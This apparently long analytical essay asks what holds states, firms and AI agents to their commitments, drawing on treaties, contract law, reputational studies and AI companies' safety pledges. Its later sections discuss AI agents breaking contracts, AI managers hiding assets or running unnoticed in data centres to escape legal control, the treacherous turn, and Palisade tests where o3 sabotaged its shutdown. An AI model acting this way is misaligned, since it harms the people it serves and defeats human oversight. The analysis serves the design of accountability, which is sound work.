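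The United States broke treaties with Native American nations as its power over them grew. It signed the first in 1778 with the Delaware, whose help it wanted against Britain, and had ratified about 370 by 1871. By then it had far more people and soldiers than any Native nation and no longer needed them as allies. The 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux and required three-quarters of their adult men to sign any agreement giving up land. After prospectors found gold there, American officials obtained signatures from only about a tenth of the men, but Congress took the land anyway in 1877.

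The Sioux could not enforce the treaty themselves, and no foreign power had a reason to do it for them. That left the American legal system, which belonged to the party that had broken the promise. In 1903, the Supreme Court held that Congress could set aside treaties with Native nations on its own authority. In 1980, it upheld an award of over $100 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills, most of it interest. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land. The award came 103 years after the breach, and a government in 1877 would have given a penalty that distant almost no weight. At 5% interest, $100 million a century away is worth less than $1 million today.

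The English East India Company came to Bengal as a trading company and ended up governing it. In 1717, the Mughal emperor allowed it to trade there free of duty for a small yearly payment. The Company depended on local rulers for safety and access, and one of them, Siraj ud-Daulah, drove it out of Calcutta in 1756. It retook the city and signed a treaty with him in February 1757 that restored its privileges. By June, it had conspired with one of his commanders, defeated him at Plassey and put the commander on the throne.

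After that, the Company treated its agreements with the rulers of Bengal as open to revision. It replaced the new ruler in 1760, fought his successor when he tried to end its traders' tax advantages, and in 1765 got the emperor's permission to collect Bengal's taxes in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. It stopped paying the emperor in the early 1770s, when he had little power to object. Each agreement gave the Company resources that made the next one easier to break, much like the small concessions in Powell's account of bargaining.

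### The price of leaving an institution

A state that leaves an institution by the permitted route breaks no promise, so it should escape most of the penalties for breach. Britain's departure from the European Union suggests that much of the difficulty and loss involved in leaving remains even then.

The European Union's treaties let any member leave after giving notice. Britain voted to leave in 2016, did so in January 2020 and left the single market at the end of that year. The withdrawal agreement required it to pay its outstanding obligations, which the Treasury put at roughly £30 billion. That payment turned out to be a small part of the total cost of leaving.

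In *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (2025), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that by 2025 British output was 6% to 8% lower than it would have been inside the European Union. They estimated that business investment was 12% to 18% lower, and employment and productivity each 3% to 4% lower. They compared Britain with similar economies, and British firms more exposed to Europe with those less exposed. Britain's economy is about £3 trillion, so even the low estimate for output means a loss of almost £200 billion a year.

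The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the British government's official forecasts, uses a smaller figure, assuming that leaving will eventually make productivity about 4% lower than it would have been. All such estimates depend on a guess about how the economy would have performed had Britain stayed, which the pandemic and the 2022 energy crisis make harder. But even the 4% estimate implies a yearly cost several times larger than the entire legal bill.

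Most of the loss comes from arrangements that firms had made over more than forty years, assuming Britain would stay. They had built supply chains that crossed the Channel several times and hired staff who could work on either side. No one imposed this loss as a punishment. Bloom and colleagues also attribute part of the damage to years of uncertainty and the time managers spent preparing. They found that forecasts made around the referendum were fairly accurate for the first five years but underestimated the effect over ten.

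Britain left regardless. If we had counted only money in the exit-cost inequality, we would have predicted that it would stay, but many voters wanted control over laws and immigration and would have accepted some economic loss to get it. The cost of leaving did influence how far Britain went. Britain kept a large body of European law in its domestic law, and Northern Ireland still follows many of the Union's rules on goods because a customs border across Ireland would have threatened the peace settlement there.

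The United States has left institutions on a larger scale. In January 2025, President Trump ordered it to withdraw from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, and both withdrawals took effect a year later. In January 2026, he ordered the government to leave 66 more bodies, 31 of them in the United Nations system. One of the 66 was the framework convention under which states negotiate on climate change.

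The losses measured so far have fallen mostly on the institutions. The United States had been the World Health Organization's largest contributor, and in May 2025 the remaining members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, 21% less than originally planned, and agreed to raise their own dues. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right for the country to leave if it gave a year's notice and paid what it owed for the current year. The United States gave notice but left about $260 million in dues unpaid, and the organisation has no practical way to collect the money.

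The United States' own losses are much harder to measure. It saves its contributions immediately, but a late warning of an epidemic or a technical standard written without American advice might harm it years from now. Britain's losses took most of a decade to build up, so small measured losses after one or two years are weak evidence that leaving did the United States little harm.

According to The Strategist's *Australia and Japan are stewards of a wavering order*, doubts about American reliability have sharpened markedly under Trump, but America's core allies have so far not responded by hedging. This could mean that they consider the alliances sound, but it could equally mean that they have no good substitute, like the carmaker whose foundry had bought up competing foundries. We could tell which explanation is right only if a substitute appeared.

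### How far the record reaches

All of these states still depended on others. Russia in 1870 had to coexist with four other great powers. Japan wanted British recognition and capital. Defaulting governments usually hope to borrow again, and even the United States uses its allies' bases. The evidence covers states whose dependence on particular partners rose or fell, and it fairly consistently links a loss of dependence to weaker commitments. It does not include any state that had outgrown all its partners and rivals at once.

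The closest case to a state that could break its commitments freely is one that no longer needed a particular partner and whose other partners didn't care how it treated that partner. The United States was in this position with the Sioux in 1877. European governments kept trading with it and lending it money, since a broken promise to the Sioux was little evidence of how it would treat a foreign bank. Its reputation among the partners it needed therefore didn't protect the Sioux. These data can't show how a state that broke its word to everyone it dealt with would behave.

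This evidence also cannot isolate the effect of strength. States become powerful along with other changes, such as new governments, new enemies and larger economies, and powerful states sign different treaties from weak ones. Leeds and Savun could adjust for some of this, but they could not observe the same state in the same year as both strong and weak. Cases where a strong state quietly kept an unwelcome promise are also easy to miss, because they left historians no event to write about.

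By the early 1770s, no ruler in Bengal could hold the East India Company to an agreement, but the Company still depended on the British government, over which those rulers had no influence. A famine, its military spending and its dividends had left the Company short of cash, and it asked the government for a loan. In 1773, Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed a law that began to bring its rule in India under government supervision. Parliament would have had less power over the Company if the taxes of Bengal had covered its debts, although the Company would still have needed Parliament to renew its charter.

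## What holds firms to their contracts and promises as they grow?

A modern firm can usually sue a partner that breaks its word, but managers seldom do. In *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) drew on interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers from six law firms and 43 companies, nearly all with plants in Wisconsin. He found that firms often settled disputes without mentioning the contract, even when it specified in detail what should happen.

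Suppose a carmaker cancels a $100,000 order for castings after the foundry has spent $12,000 on metal that it now has to scrap. The foundry had also expected a $10,000 profit. By law, the carmaker owes both sums, $22,000 in total. But all ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked about cancellations expected to pay only for major expenses such as the scrapped metal, and all 17 sales staff said they often had to accept this. One lawyer's clients objected when he called a cancellation a breach of contract, because they saw nothing wrong with cancelling.

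Some firms had no contract to enforce. A packaging manufacturer checked samples of its orders from four years and found that, in 60% to 75% of them, it had either failed to agree terms with the customer or formed no binding contract. Buyers and sellers often sent each other forms with conflicting conditions on the back, which nobody read.

These firms mostly kept their promises anyway. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for 25 years, and purchasing agents swapped stories about bad suppliers. Both sides also wanted more business. Only five of the 12 purchasing agents had been in a contract dispute where both sides had lawyers, and none had been through a trial.

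Courts matter most when the relationship between the firms is over. The contract cases that firms fought to the end often involved a car dealer whose manufacturer had cancelled his franchise. The dealer had tools that fitted no other make of car and no future business with the manufacturer to protect, so he lost little by suing.

Macaulay warned that his sample might be biased, and managers today may be quicker to sue. He also noticed that a firm's size affected the terms of its contracts. Suppliers to General Motors mostly dealt on its terms, and car manufacturers wrote agreements giving their suppliers very few legal rights. Yet even a giant firm could depend on a small supplier once production of an essential part had begun, because it had no time to find another.

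### Agreements kept for the sake of the next one

*Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2002) uses the term "relational contract" for an informal agreement that the parties keep because they value their future relationship. Such agreements exist inside firms as well as between them. They hold only if the gain from cheating stays below the value of later dealings. The paper shows that this gain depends on who owns the assets.

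Suppose a carmaker promises a foundry a $10 million bonus for careful finishing, which no court could measure. Breaking the promise would end future cooperation that the carmaker expects to be worth $8 million. If the carmaker owns the foundry, it can refuse to pay the bonus and still keep the castings. This saves $10 million, more than the cooperation is worth, so it breaks the promise. If the foundry is independent, it owns the castings and can bargain over them when the carmaker refuses to pay. If the carmaker ends up paying $6 million extra for them, cheating saves it only $4 million, so it keeps the promise.

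An independent foundry faces a different temptation, because in a year of shortage it could hold out for more than the agreed bonus. A firm that grows by buying its suppliers therefore removes some reasons to cheat and adds others, even if its managers are as patient as before. Formal contracts may also help. Looking back on two decades of joint research, Gibbons, Baker and Murphy describe later work on how such contracts might make it easier for firms to adapt informally.

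### Breaking a contract and paying for it

When a firm breaks a contract, an American or English court usually orders it to pay damages instead of forcing it to do what it promised. The damages are meant to leave the other party as well off as if the firm had kept the contract.

Suppose a foundry would gain $7 million by dropping one customer for another, and its only loss would be damages equal to the first customer's loss. If that loss is $5 million, the foundry leaves, pays the damages and is $2 million better off, while the customer is no worse off. If the loss is $9 million, the foundry stays. The American judge Richard Posner argued that the law should allow breach in the first case, which lawyers call "efficient breach", because someone gains and nobody loses.

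One objection is that damages often fall short of the real loss. If the customer loses $9 million but can prove only $6 million, the foundry still gains $1 million by leaving, and the customer bears the remaining $3 million. Legal fees make this worse, so the winner of a lawsuit may get, in Macaulay's words, "vindication but not much money".

The legal scholar Daniel Friedmann objected that the foundry could ask to be released. In the first case, the customer might agree for $6 million, and each side would gain $1 million. Efficient breach instead gives the whole gain to the party that breaks the contract. Posner's defenders reply that such bargaining takes time and may fail. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin objects on moral grounds that people ought to keep their promises, and that a law that treats payment as just as good may weaken their habit of doing so.

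Damages depend on the victim's loss, not on the wealth of the firm that pays them. A foundry ten times as large would owe the same $5 million.

### How bankruptcy releases a debtor

A firm that can't pay its debts may be able to shed them. Under Chapter 11 of American bankruptcy law, a company can reject many contracts it has not finished performing. Its partner can then claim damages, but usually has to share whatever is available with the other unsecured creditors. If they receive 20 cents on the dollar, a $5 million claim brings in $1 million.

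In 2005, a bankruptcy court let United Airlines hand its pension plans to the government's pension insurer. The plans were about $9.8 billion short of what the airline had promised its workers, and the insurer covered about $6.6 billion of that. United kept flying and left bankruptcy the next year, though its shareholders lost their investment. Because bankruptcy often wipes out the owners' investment when it releases a company from its promises, owners have little reason to choose it while the company is doing well.

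As a firm grows richer, it may find damages easier to pay, but it also finds them harder to escape through bankruptcy. In 2021, Johnson & Johnson moved its liability for tens of thousands of claims over its talcum powder into a new subsidiary, which then filed for bankruptcy. An appeals court rejected the filing in 2023 because the subsidiary could draw on its parent's money and so was not in financial distress. Two later attempts also failed.

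### When a firm could do more harm than it could pay for

Having few assets may weaken the threat of damages against a firm, even without bankruptcy. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because $30,000 is all they can lose. Lawyers call such a person "judgment proof".

Suppose a chemical firm has a 10% chance next year of an accident that would do $100 million of damage to its neighbours. A $3 million safety system would cut that chance to 4%, preventing $6 million of expected damage, so it is well worth buying. The firm must pay for any damage it causes, up to the value of its assets. The table leaves out the small effect of the system's price on those assets.

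| Firm's assets, $ million | Expected payment without the system | Expected payment with it | Saving | Does the firm spend $3 million on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | No |
| 100 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | Yes |

The smallest firm doesn't buy the safety system because most of the benefit would go to neighbours whom it could never fully compensate. It may also run a business that it ought to close. If the business earns $5 million a year before any accident, the firm will run it because it expects to pay out only $4 million. But even with the safety system, safety spending and expected damage would total $7 million a year, more than the business earns.

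A court can improve the outcome by making the firm pay only if it took too little care. The smallest firm would then buy the system, because spending $3 million would save it $4 million in expected payments. But it would still run the business, because it would no longer pay for any accidents.

Insurance could close the gap, but a poor firm has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, if the person with $30,000 bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses they would never have borne. Governments can require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance. Shavell (2005) warned in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such rules can shut out some poorer firms that ought to operate. Compulsory insurance can also make firms less careful when insurers can't see how much care they take.

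In the table, growth solves the problem because the possible damage stays at $100 million, but the problem returns if the damage grows too. A firm with $1 billion that could do $20 billion of damage would ignore most of the harm, just as the small firm did. Its contracts would have the same weakness if it promised more than it could pay. The gap between what a firm owes and what it can pay could be especially wide for a company run by an AI system that kept almost no money of its own.

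### Who stops dealing with a firm that cheats

If courts deter a firm too little, the threat of losing customers and investors may still deter it. In the best-known attempt to measure that loss, Karpoff and several co-authors found that it differed greatly between two kinds of wrongdoing.

In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin examined all 585 enforcement actions that American authorities began over false accounts between 1978 and 2002. They measured how much each firm's share value fell when the news came out, then subtracted the expected fines and legal settlements and the amount by which the false accounts had inflated the shares. They treated the rest as the cost of a lost reputation, meaning lower sales and more expensive loans and contracts.

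The firms lost 38% of their value on average. A firm worth $1 billion would therefore lose $380 million. Using the study's average proportions, about $93 million of this would correct the inflated price, $33 million would reflect legal penalties, and $253 million would come from lost reputation. The reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties.

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that firms that broke environmental law lost about as much in share value as their legal penalties cost them. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the sample was 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with penalties on record for 148 of them, and shares fell by 1.69% on average over the two days around the first report of an allegation.

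| | False accounts | Environmental violations |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 585 | 478 |
| Average fall in share value | 38% | 1.69% at the first report of an allegation |
| Legal penalties | 8.8% of the fall | Similar in size to the fall |
| Lost reputation | 66.6% of the fall | 20.5% of the fall, but statistically no different from zero |
| Who was mainly harmed | Investors, who trade with the firm | Neighbours and the public |

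(The 20.5% leaves out cases that first reached the press when the firm settled.)

Investors who discover that a firm has lied in its accounts have good reason to distrust its next accounts, so they demand a higher return. But customers who buy steel from a plant that pollutes a river still get sound steel, so the pollution gives them no reason to buy elsewhere unless they care about the river. Similarly, European lenders had little reason to stop dealing with the United States when it broke its treaty with the Sioux.

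The two studies alone don't establish this explanation, because false accounts differ from pollution in other ways. Managers often falsify accounts to hide a business that is doing badly. The method counts any unexplained loss as lost reputation, so some of the $253 million may reflect bad news about the firm's prospects.

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) provides a better test because it compares harm to customers or investors with harm to others under the same British regulators. Those regulators announced each case only once, together with the penalty, so the share price reacted to a single piece of news. Reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines, but only when the victims were customers or investors. In an earlier version of the paper, fines for harming anyone else had, if anything, a slightly positive effect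 on share prices.

Suppose a bank could make $50 million by misconduct that would certainly bring a $10 million fine. If it cheated its own customers, it might lose another $90 million from damage to its reputation, so it would do better to behave. If it harmed outsiders, it would lose only the fine and keep $40 million. The same economists concluded in VoxEU that regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims are outsiders.

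Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the original pollution analysis and applied it to more recent violations. They again found no significant reputational loss on average.

Growth makes this worse for outsiders if fines don't keep pace. In *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999) found no significant relationship between a firm's size and its legal penalties. The average fine or damages award in the later study was $13.2 million, which would be 13% of a $100 million firm's value but only about 0.01% of a $100 billion firm's. *Profiting from Pollution*, a study of civil cases under America's Clean Air Act, estimates that firms profited from breaking the law in 36% of cases even after paying their fines, and that almost every large violation was profitable.

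### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Some firms make promises to the general public. Usually nobody can sue over such a promise because nobody has paid for it, and most of the people it protects are outside the firm. The companies developing the most advanced AI systems have made several such promises.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

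Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy instead provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports and a procedure for outside review.

*Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the industry had not reached the consensus on risk the company had hoped for. The company argued that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member favored more flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to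 the mast".

Critics argue that the pledge was meant to limit the company's later choices. A promise to pause restrains the company only once safeguards fall behind the models, and competitors were always likely to be moving ahead when that happened. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, told TIME magazine that without a fixed trigger, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

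Both arguments may be right. A pause by one company might achieve very little, in which case the pledge was a poor one. But anyone who relied on the pledge in 2023 would still have been wrong about what Anthropic would do.

Anthropic also stood to lose more by keeping its pledge than by dropping it. Pausing would have delayed the company's progress by months, and dropping the pledge exposed it to no damages. Most of the customers and investors who could have punished the company want better models soon, so they stood to gain from the change. Some customers and staff chose Anthropic for its caution and may think less of it now. The clearest visible harm to the company so far has been bad publicity, such as PC Gamer's article *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

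Governments are better placed than other outside parties to impose terms on firms. GovAI notes that policies like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in that much in under an hour. The law also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a developer that finds a safeguard burdensome can often remove it from the framework rather than violate it.

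### OpenAI and the attorneys general

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had made promises that were harder to change. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit would control the subsidiary, and investors' returns would be capped. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

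In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would get shares but lose control. OpenAI said it needed far more capital than it had imagined, and that investors wanted ordinary shares. In March 2025, it agreed to a funding round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese company SoftBank, which could shrink to $20 billion if the restructuring was not complete by the end of the year.

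Former employees, academics and others urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. They argued that the nonprofit's control existed to protect the public if profit and safety conflicted, and that OpenAI had no right to sell that protection. The two attorneys general had a say because OpenAI is based in California and incorporated in Delaware, and each state supervises the use of charitable assets.

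In May 2025, after talks with the offices of the California and Delaware attorneys general, OpenAI said that its nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and received about 26% of its shares, then worth around $130 billion. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the nonprofit can block a model's release.

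OpenAI removed its caps on investors' profits. If the company does moderately well, the nonprofit is probably better off with 26% of it than with any profits above the caps. But if OpenAI becomes as valuable as its founders thought it might, investors will keep a great deal of money that the old terms would have given to the nonprofit. Critics also point out that the nonprofit and the company have mostly the same board members, so the nonprofit's control may be weak in practice.

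OpenAI spent most of a year negotiating its restructuring and gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control, but it got the capital it wanted. Its need for money gave investors the power to demand new terms, and that power will shrink if OpenAI can one day pay for its own growth. The attorneys general's authority came from charity law, so it did not depend on OpenAI needing anything from them. They would have had far less to bargain with if OpenAI had started as an ordinary company and merely announced that it would put the public first.

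## What could an AI agent lose by breaking a commitment?

California and Delaware had power over OpenAI because it was a registered company with charitable assets. An AI agent running on one of OpenAI's models is a program in which a language model plans how to do a task, acts through tools such as email or a payment account, observes the result and plans again. It has no registration or assets of its own, so if it breaks a promise, the loss may fall entirely on someone else.

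Suppose a foundry uses an AI agent to buy scrap metal. In January, the agent agrees to buy 500 tonnes a month from a dealer for a year at $400 a tonne. By the end of June, the market price has fallen to $340, so the agent could save $30,000 a month by buying elsewhere.

### What each tie needs

A contract binds only someone a court can order to pay. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) points out that the law does not generally treat an AI agent as a person that must answer for a breach, though the people or companies behind it may be liable. The dealer would therefore sue the foundry rather than the agent, which has no money for a court to take.

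To have a reputation, an agent needs a persistent identity, meaning that others can recognise it as the same agent over time. The dealer will probably remember that the foundry let him down, but he may not know which model the foundry was using. The foundry could switch to another company's model the following week without his noticing.

The agent's place in an institution also belongs to someone else. If the agent buys through an online metals exchange, the foundry holds the account and would lose access if the exchange closed it. The agent's sunk investments belong to the foundry too. After six months, the agent may have useful notes on how the dealer grades his scrap, but the foundry paid for them and can give them to the next agent.

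The agent must also remember its promise. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus the software around it, which may include a memory module. The paper also lists losing track of a task among the known faults of language models. An agent with no record of January's promise can break it without defecting, much as the foundry did when its furnace exploded.

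Even an agent that remembers may have no stake in what happens later. If its only goal is to buy July's metal as cheaply as possible, the dealer's trust in August is worth nothing to it. Its discount factor is effectively zero, so any gain is enough reason to cheat. A firm's owners may be impatient too, but if the firm ruins its prospects, their shares will sell for less.

It is uncertain how far today's agents pursue goals beyond their tasks. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that an agent's goals come from its training, its developer's instructions and its user's request, and that no human fully controls the mixture. They mean only that agents act as if they had goals, not that agents feel anything about those goals.

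An AI agent depends on others more than most firms do, because it can't run unless somebody pays for its computing. But it depends on the foundry and the model's developer, not on the dealer, who can't switch it off.

| What a tie needs | State | Firm | Deployed AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets that others can seize | Some, mostly abroad | Whatever it owns | None, though its user and developer have some |
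| Persistent identity | Yes, even after a change of government | Yes, through its registration | Usually only its user's account or its developer's brand |
| Memory of the promise | Archives and officials | Files and staff | Whatever the software around the model stores |
| Goals beyond the present task | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| Dependence on the other party | Often | Often | Seldom |

The foundry's commitments still restrain its agent if the agent takes the foundry's losses into account. Buying elsewhere would save the foundry $180,000 over the remaining six months, but the foundry would owe the dealer about the same amount in damages. It would also have to pay lawyers and deal with suppliers who trusted it less, so it would rather keep the contract. An agent that aims to minimise July's metal bill would break the contract to save $30,000.

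Firms have the same problem with human staff, which is why the law can hold an employee liable as well as the employer. Arbel and colleagues give the example of a Walmart worker who goes on a murderous rampage. Punishing only Walmart would do little good if its managers couldn't have seen the attack coming. A human buyer who broke contracts without permission could also lose their job and the respect of others in the trade. The foundry can switch off or replace its AI buyer, but this deters the agent only if being switched off would interfere with something it is trying to achieve.

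### When a new name costs nothing

An agent with a bad reputation could try to escape it by changing its name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001).

In their model, members of a large population repeatedly meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. They can see the record attached to a partner's name, but anyone can take a new name for free. Newcomers also replace people who leave, so a name with no record could belong to an honest newcomer or a returning cheat.

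If everyone trusted new names, a cheat could exploit a partner in every round and return each time as somebody else. Established players therefore have to treat newcomers badly for a while, and newcomers have to put up with it until they have earned a record. Friedman and Resnick called this paying dues. They proved that no other arrangement supports much more cooperation, as long as players occasionally make mistakes. (Without mistakes, the whole population could threaten to stop cooperating as soon as any newcomer cheated. With mistakes, it would soon have to carry out that threat by accident.)

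We can work out how long the dues must last for the earlier agent that could gain 100 by cheating once but stayed honest to protect future dealings worth 190 (10 a period, with a discount factor of 0.95). If it can return under a new name and win trust at once, cheating costs it nothing. If partners distrust every new name for k periods, cheating costs it

190 × (1 − 0.95ᵏ),

which first exceeds 100 when k is 15. Honest newcomers have to wait 15 periods as well, and each gives up about 107.

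Friedman and Resnick considered two alternatives. One is to charge for new names. In our example, a fee of 106 would be enough to deter cheating, but an honest newcomer who planned to stay for only eight periods would earn 67, so they wouldn't join. The other is to give each person a single free name that they can't replace. An authority would check that nobody applied twice, and encryption would keep it from knowing who had which name.

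All of this is harder with AI agents because, as Arbel and colleagues note, starting another copy of a model is far easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a company. The waiting period deters our cheat because the cheat loses 15 periods of good business. But someone running many agents could have fifty of them earn records at the same time, then cheat with one and continue with the other forty-nine. For AI agents, a new name probably has to carry a fee as well as a wait. To offer a single free name, the authority would first have to decide whether two copies of a model are one applicant or two.

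### Which copy carries the debt?

Suppose the foundry makes nine copies of its buying agent, and one of them buys December's metal from somebody else. Under the contract, the foundry owes the damages whichever copy did it. But the copy's identity matters a great deal when the dealer is deciding whom to distrust, or when a legal penalty is meant to deter the agent itself.

The dealer could reasonably distrust every agent that runs on the same model, since copies of a model tend to behave alike. That would give the model's developer, which does have a lasting name, a reason to build agents that keep their word. But it would do little to restrain any single copy. If the breach cost the model's users $50,000 in lost trust and a million copies were running, the average loss would be five cents per copy.

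If the foundry merges the memories of two copies, the resulting agent may have promised to buy the same month's metal from two dealers. If the developer retrains the model, the agent may remember its promises but be less inclined to keep them. If the foundry installs a different model and keeps the old notes, the new model inherits a spotless record it did not earn. A firm also changes when new managers arrive, but it still owes its old debts.

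Arbel and colleagues use two imaginary twins, Anna and Betty, to show whom a penalty would have to reach. Whenever Betty misbehaves, people blame Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is satisfied as long as either of them succeeds, one can take the punishment while the other carries on, so the law has to punish both. Copies of an AI could be in either position, depending on whether each one treats the others' success as its own.

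A little evidence on this question comes from 2025 tests by Palisade Research, cited by Arbel and colleagues. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told the models that the machine held their only copy, resistance rose in every model that had already resisted. This suggests that some models treat a surviving copy as a partial substitute for themselves, but they may also have been reacting to a more dramatic prompt.

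### Companies that people own and AI runs

Arbel and colleagues divide the problem of AI identity into two parts. "Thin" identity means connecting each action by an AI to a human responsible for it. "Thick" identity means sorting AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches whatever made the decision. They propose to provide both through a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation".

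People would own the company and be listed in a public registry, while AI systems would run it. The company could hold property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. As with an ordinary company, the owners could usually lose no more than they had invested.

A secure certificate would show when the company had acted. An AI manager would use a secret digital key to issue limited permissions to other AI systems. It might allow one copy to read price lists and another to spend up to $100. The dealer's software would check each permission against the registry before accepting an order. Whatever an AI did with a valid permission would count as the company's act, even if the company claimed that a subordinate had gone too far.

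Under this scheme, the debt belongs to the company rather than to any copy, so the company would still owe the dealer after its AI systems had been copied, merged, retrained or replaced. The cost of registering a company and giving it some capital would also work like Friedman and Resnick's entry fee.

The argument for thick identity depends on what Arbel and colleagues call the "resource constraint thesis". An AI agent needs resources, above all computing power, for almost any goal. If it can hold them only through its company, it will take care not to lose them, so it will avoid breaches that lead to damages and give wide permissions only to AI systems that share its goals. An AI booking a trip to Istanbul might let another AI that prefers Copenhagen compare taxi prices, but not spend the travel budget. Companies whose managers chose badly would run out of money, so over time the surviving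 companies should behave more like single agents.

This reasoning seems sound for agents that plan ahead and have lasting goals. But for an agent whose goal ends with July's metal order, the company's balance in August doesn't matter. In an online simulation built by Arbel and colleagues, language models adjust to changes in legal penalties. That is weaker evidence than seeing an agent give up a real gain to protect its company.

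They also discuss the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well only until it is strong enough not to. The worry is that a company might speed this up by giving an AI resources that it could not easily get otherwise. They reply that, even if this is partly right, courts could see and seize those resources, and an AI with a steady legal income would have less to gain by going rogue. Other AI-run companies that profited from trade would also have a reason to resist one that went rogue. They don't claim that this would solve the problem on its own.

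These replies hold only while courts can seize the assets, the other companies would lose more from the turn than they would gain by joining it, and the AI can use its legal income. Arbel and colleagues concede that human owners might not let an AI spend the company's money on its own goals, and might instead take the profits and close the company.

### Resources outside the scheme

The resource constraint thesis is weaker for an agent that can get what it needs elsewhere. Suppose an AI manager runs a company with $10 million in assets. By breaking the company's contracts, it could get $4 million that no court can reach, and it could hide $5 million of the company's assets before a court froze the rest. It would then have $9 million outside the courts' control.

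How much the $9 million is worth depends on what sellers of computing power charge an unregistered customer. If they charge five times the normal price to make up for the risk, it buys only what $1.8 million would buy inside the scheme. The table compares this with the part of the $10 million that the manager can use for its own goals if it stays, leaving out later earnings.

| Share of the company's assets that the manager can use | Price of computing outside | Value of staying, $ million | Value of leaving, $ million | What the manager does |
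|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Five times normal | 10 | 1.8 | Stays |
| All | Normal | 10 | 9 | Stays |
| One-fifth | Five times normal | 2 | 1.8 | Stays |
| One-fifth | Three times normal | 2 | 3 | Leaves |

The scheme therefore binds the manager only while outside resources are expensive or hard to get. An agent that could break into a data centre and run there unnoticed would pay nothing for computing. It would then be like Bulow and Rogoff's borrower, which could afford to default once it had a safe place for its savings.

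Arbel and colleagues want the law to close off such alternatives. AI agents would have to register before doing significant business, and the businesses they dealt with would have to check their certificates. They doubt that voluntary checks would be enough, because some agents will present false credentials, some customers prefer secrecy, and others would rather not know. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had a chance to check anything. Some agents would probably evade a mandate for the same reasons. A rogue agent needs only one seller of computing power willing to deal with it, perhaps in a country without such a law.

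### A contract that blocks the breach

The designs so far try to give the agent more to lose. Ciliberto and colleagues instead try to stop the agent from carrying out a breach at all. Their framework resembles the time lock on Schelling's bank vault.

In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may send the family's passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10 by a model that both sides chose. The agency gets €300 if the agent completes the job.

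The agent runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock, which also holds the passport and the €300. To use a tool, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that doing so can't break the contract. A small program checks the proof, and the tool runs only if the proof is valid. The untrusted agent has to find the proof, which may be hard, but checking it is easy.

The statement that the agent has to prove is, in simplified form:

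for every state s that matches what the agent can see and satisfies the contract, D(s, s′) holds for at least one state s′, and every such s′ satisfies the contract.

Here D is a model of the tool, and D(s, s′) means that using the tool in state s could lead to state s′. Suppose the agent has committed €900 and wants to book a room for up to €1,000, including fees. The total can't exceed €1,900, so a proof exists. If the room could cost €1,200, the total might reach €2,100, and the Airlock will refuse the booking. Because prices and other facts may change while the agent prepares its proof, the full version also covers a limited number of steps between when the agent last checks them and when it acts.

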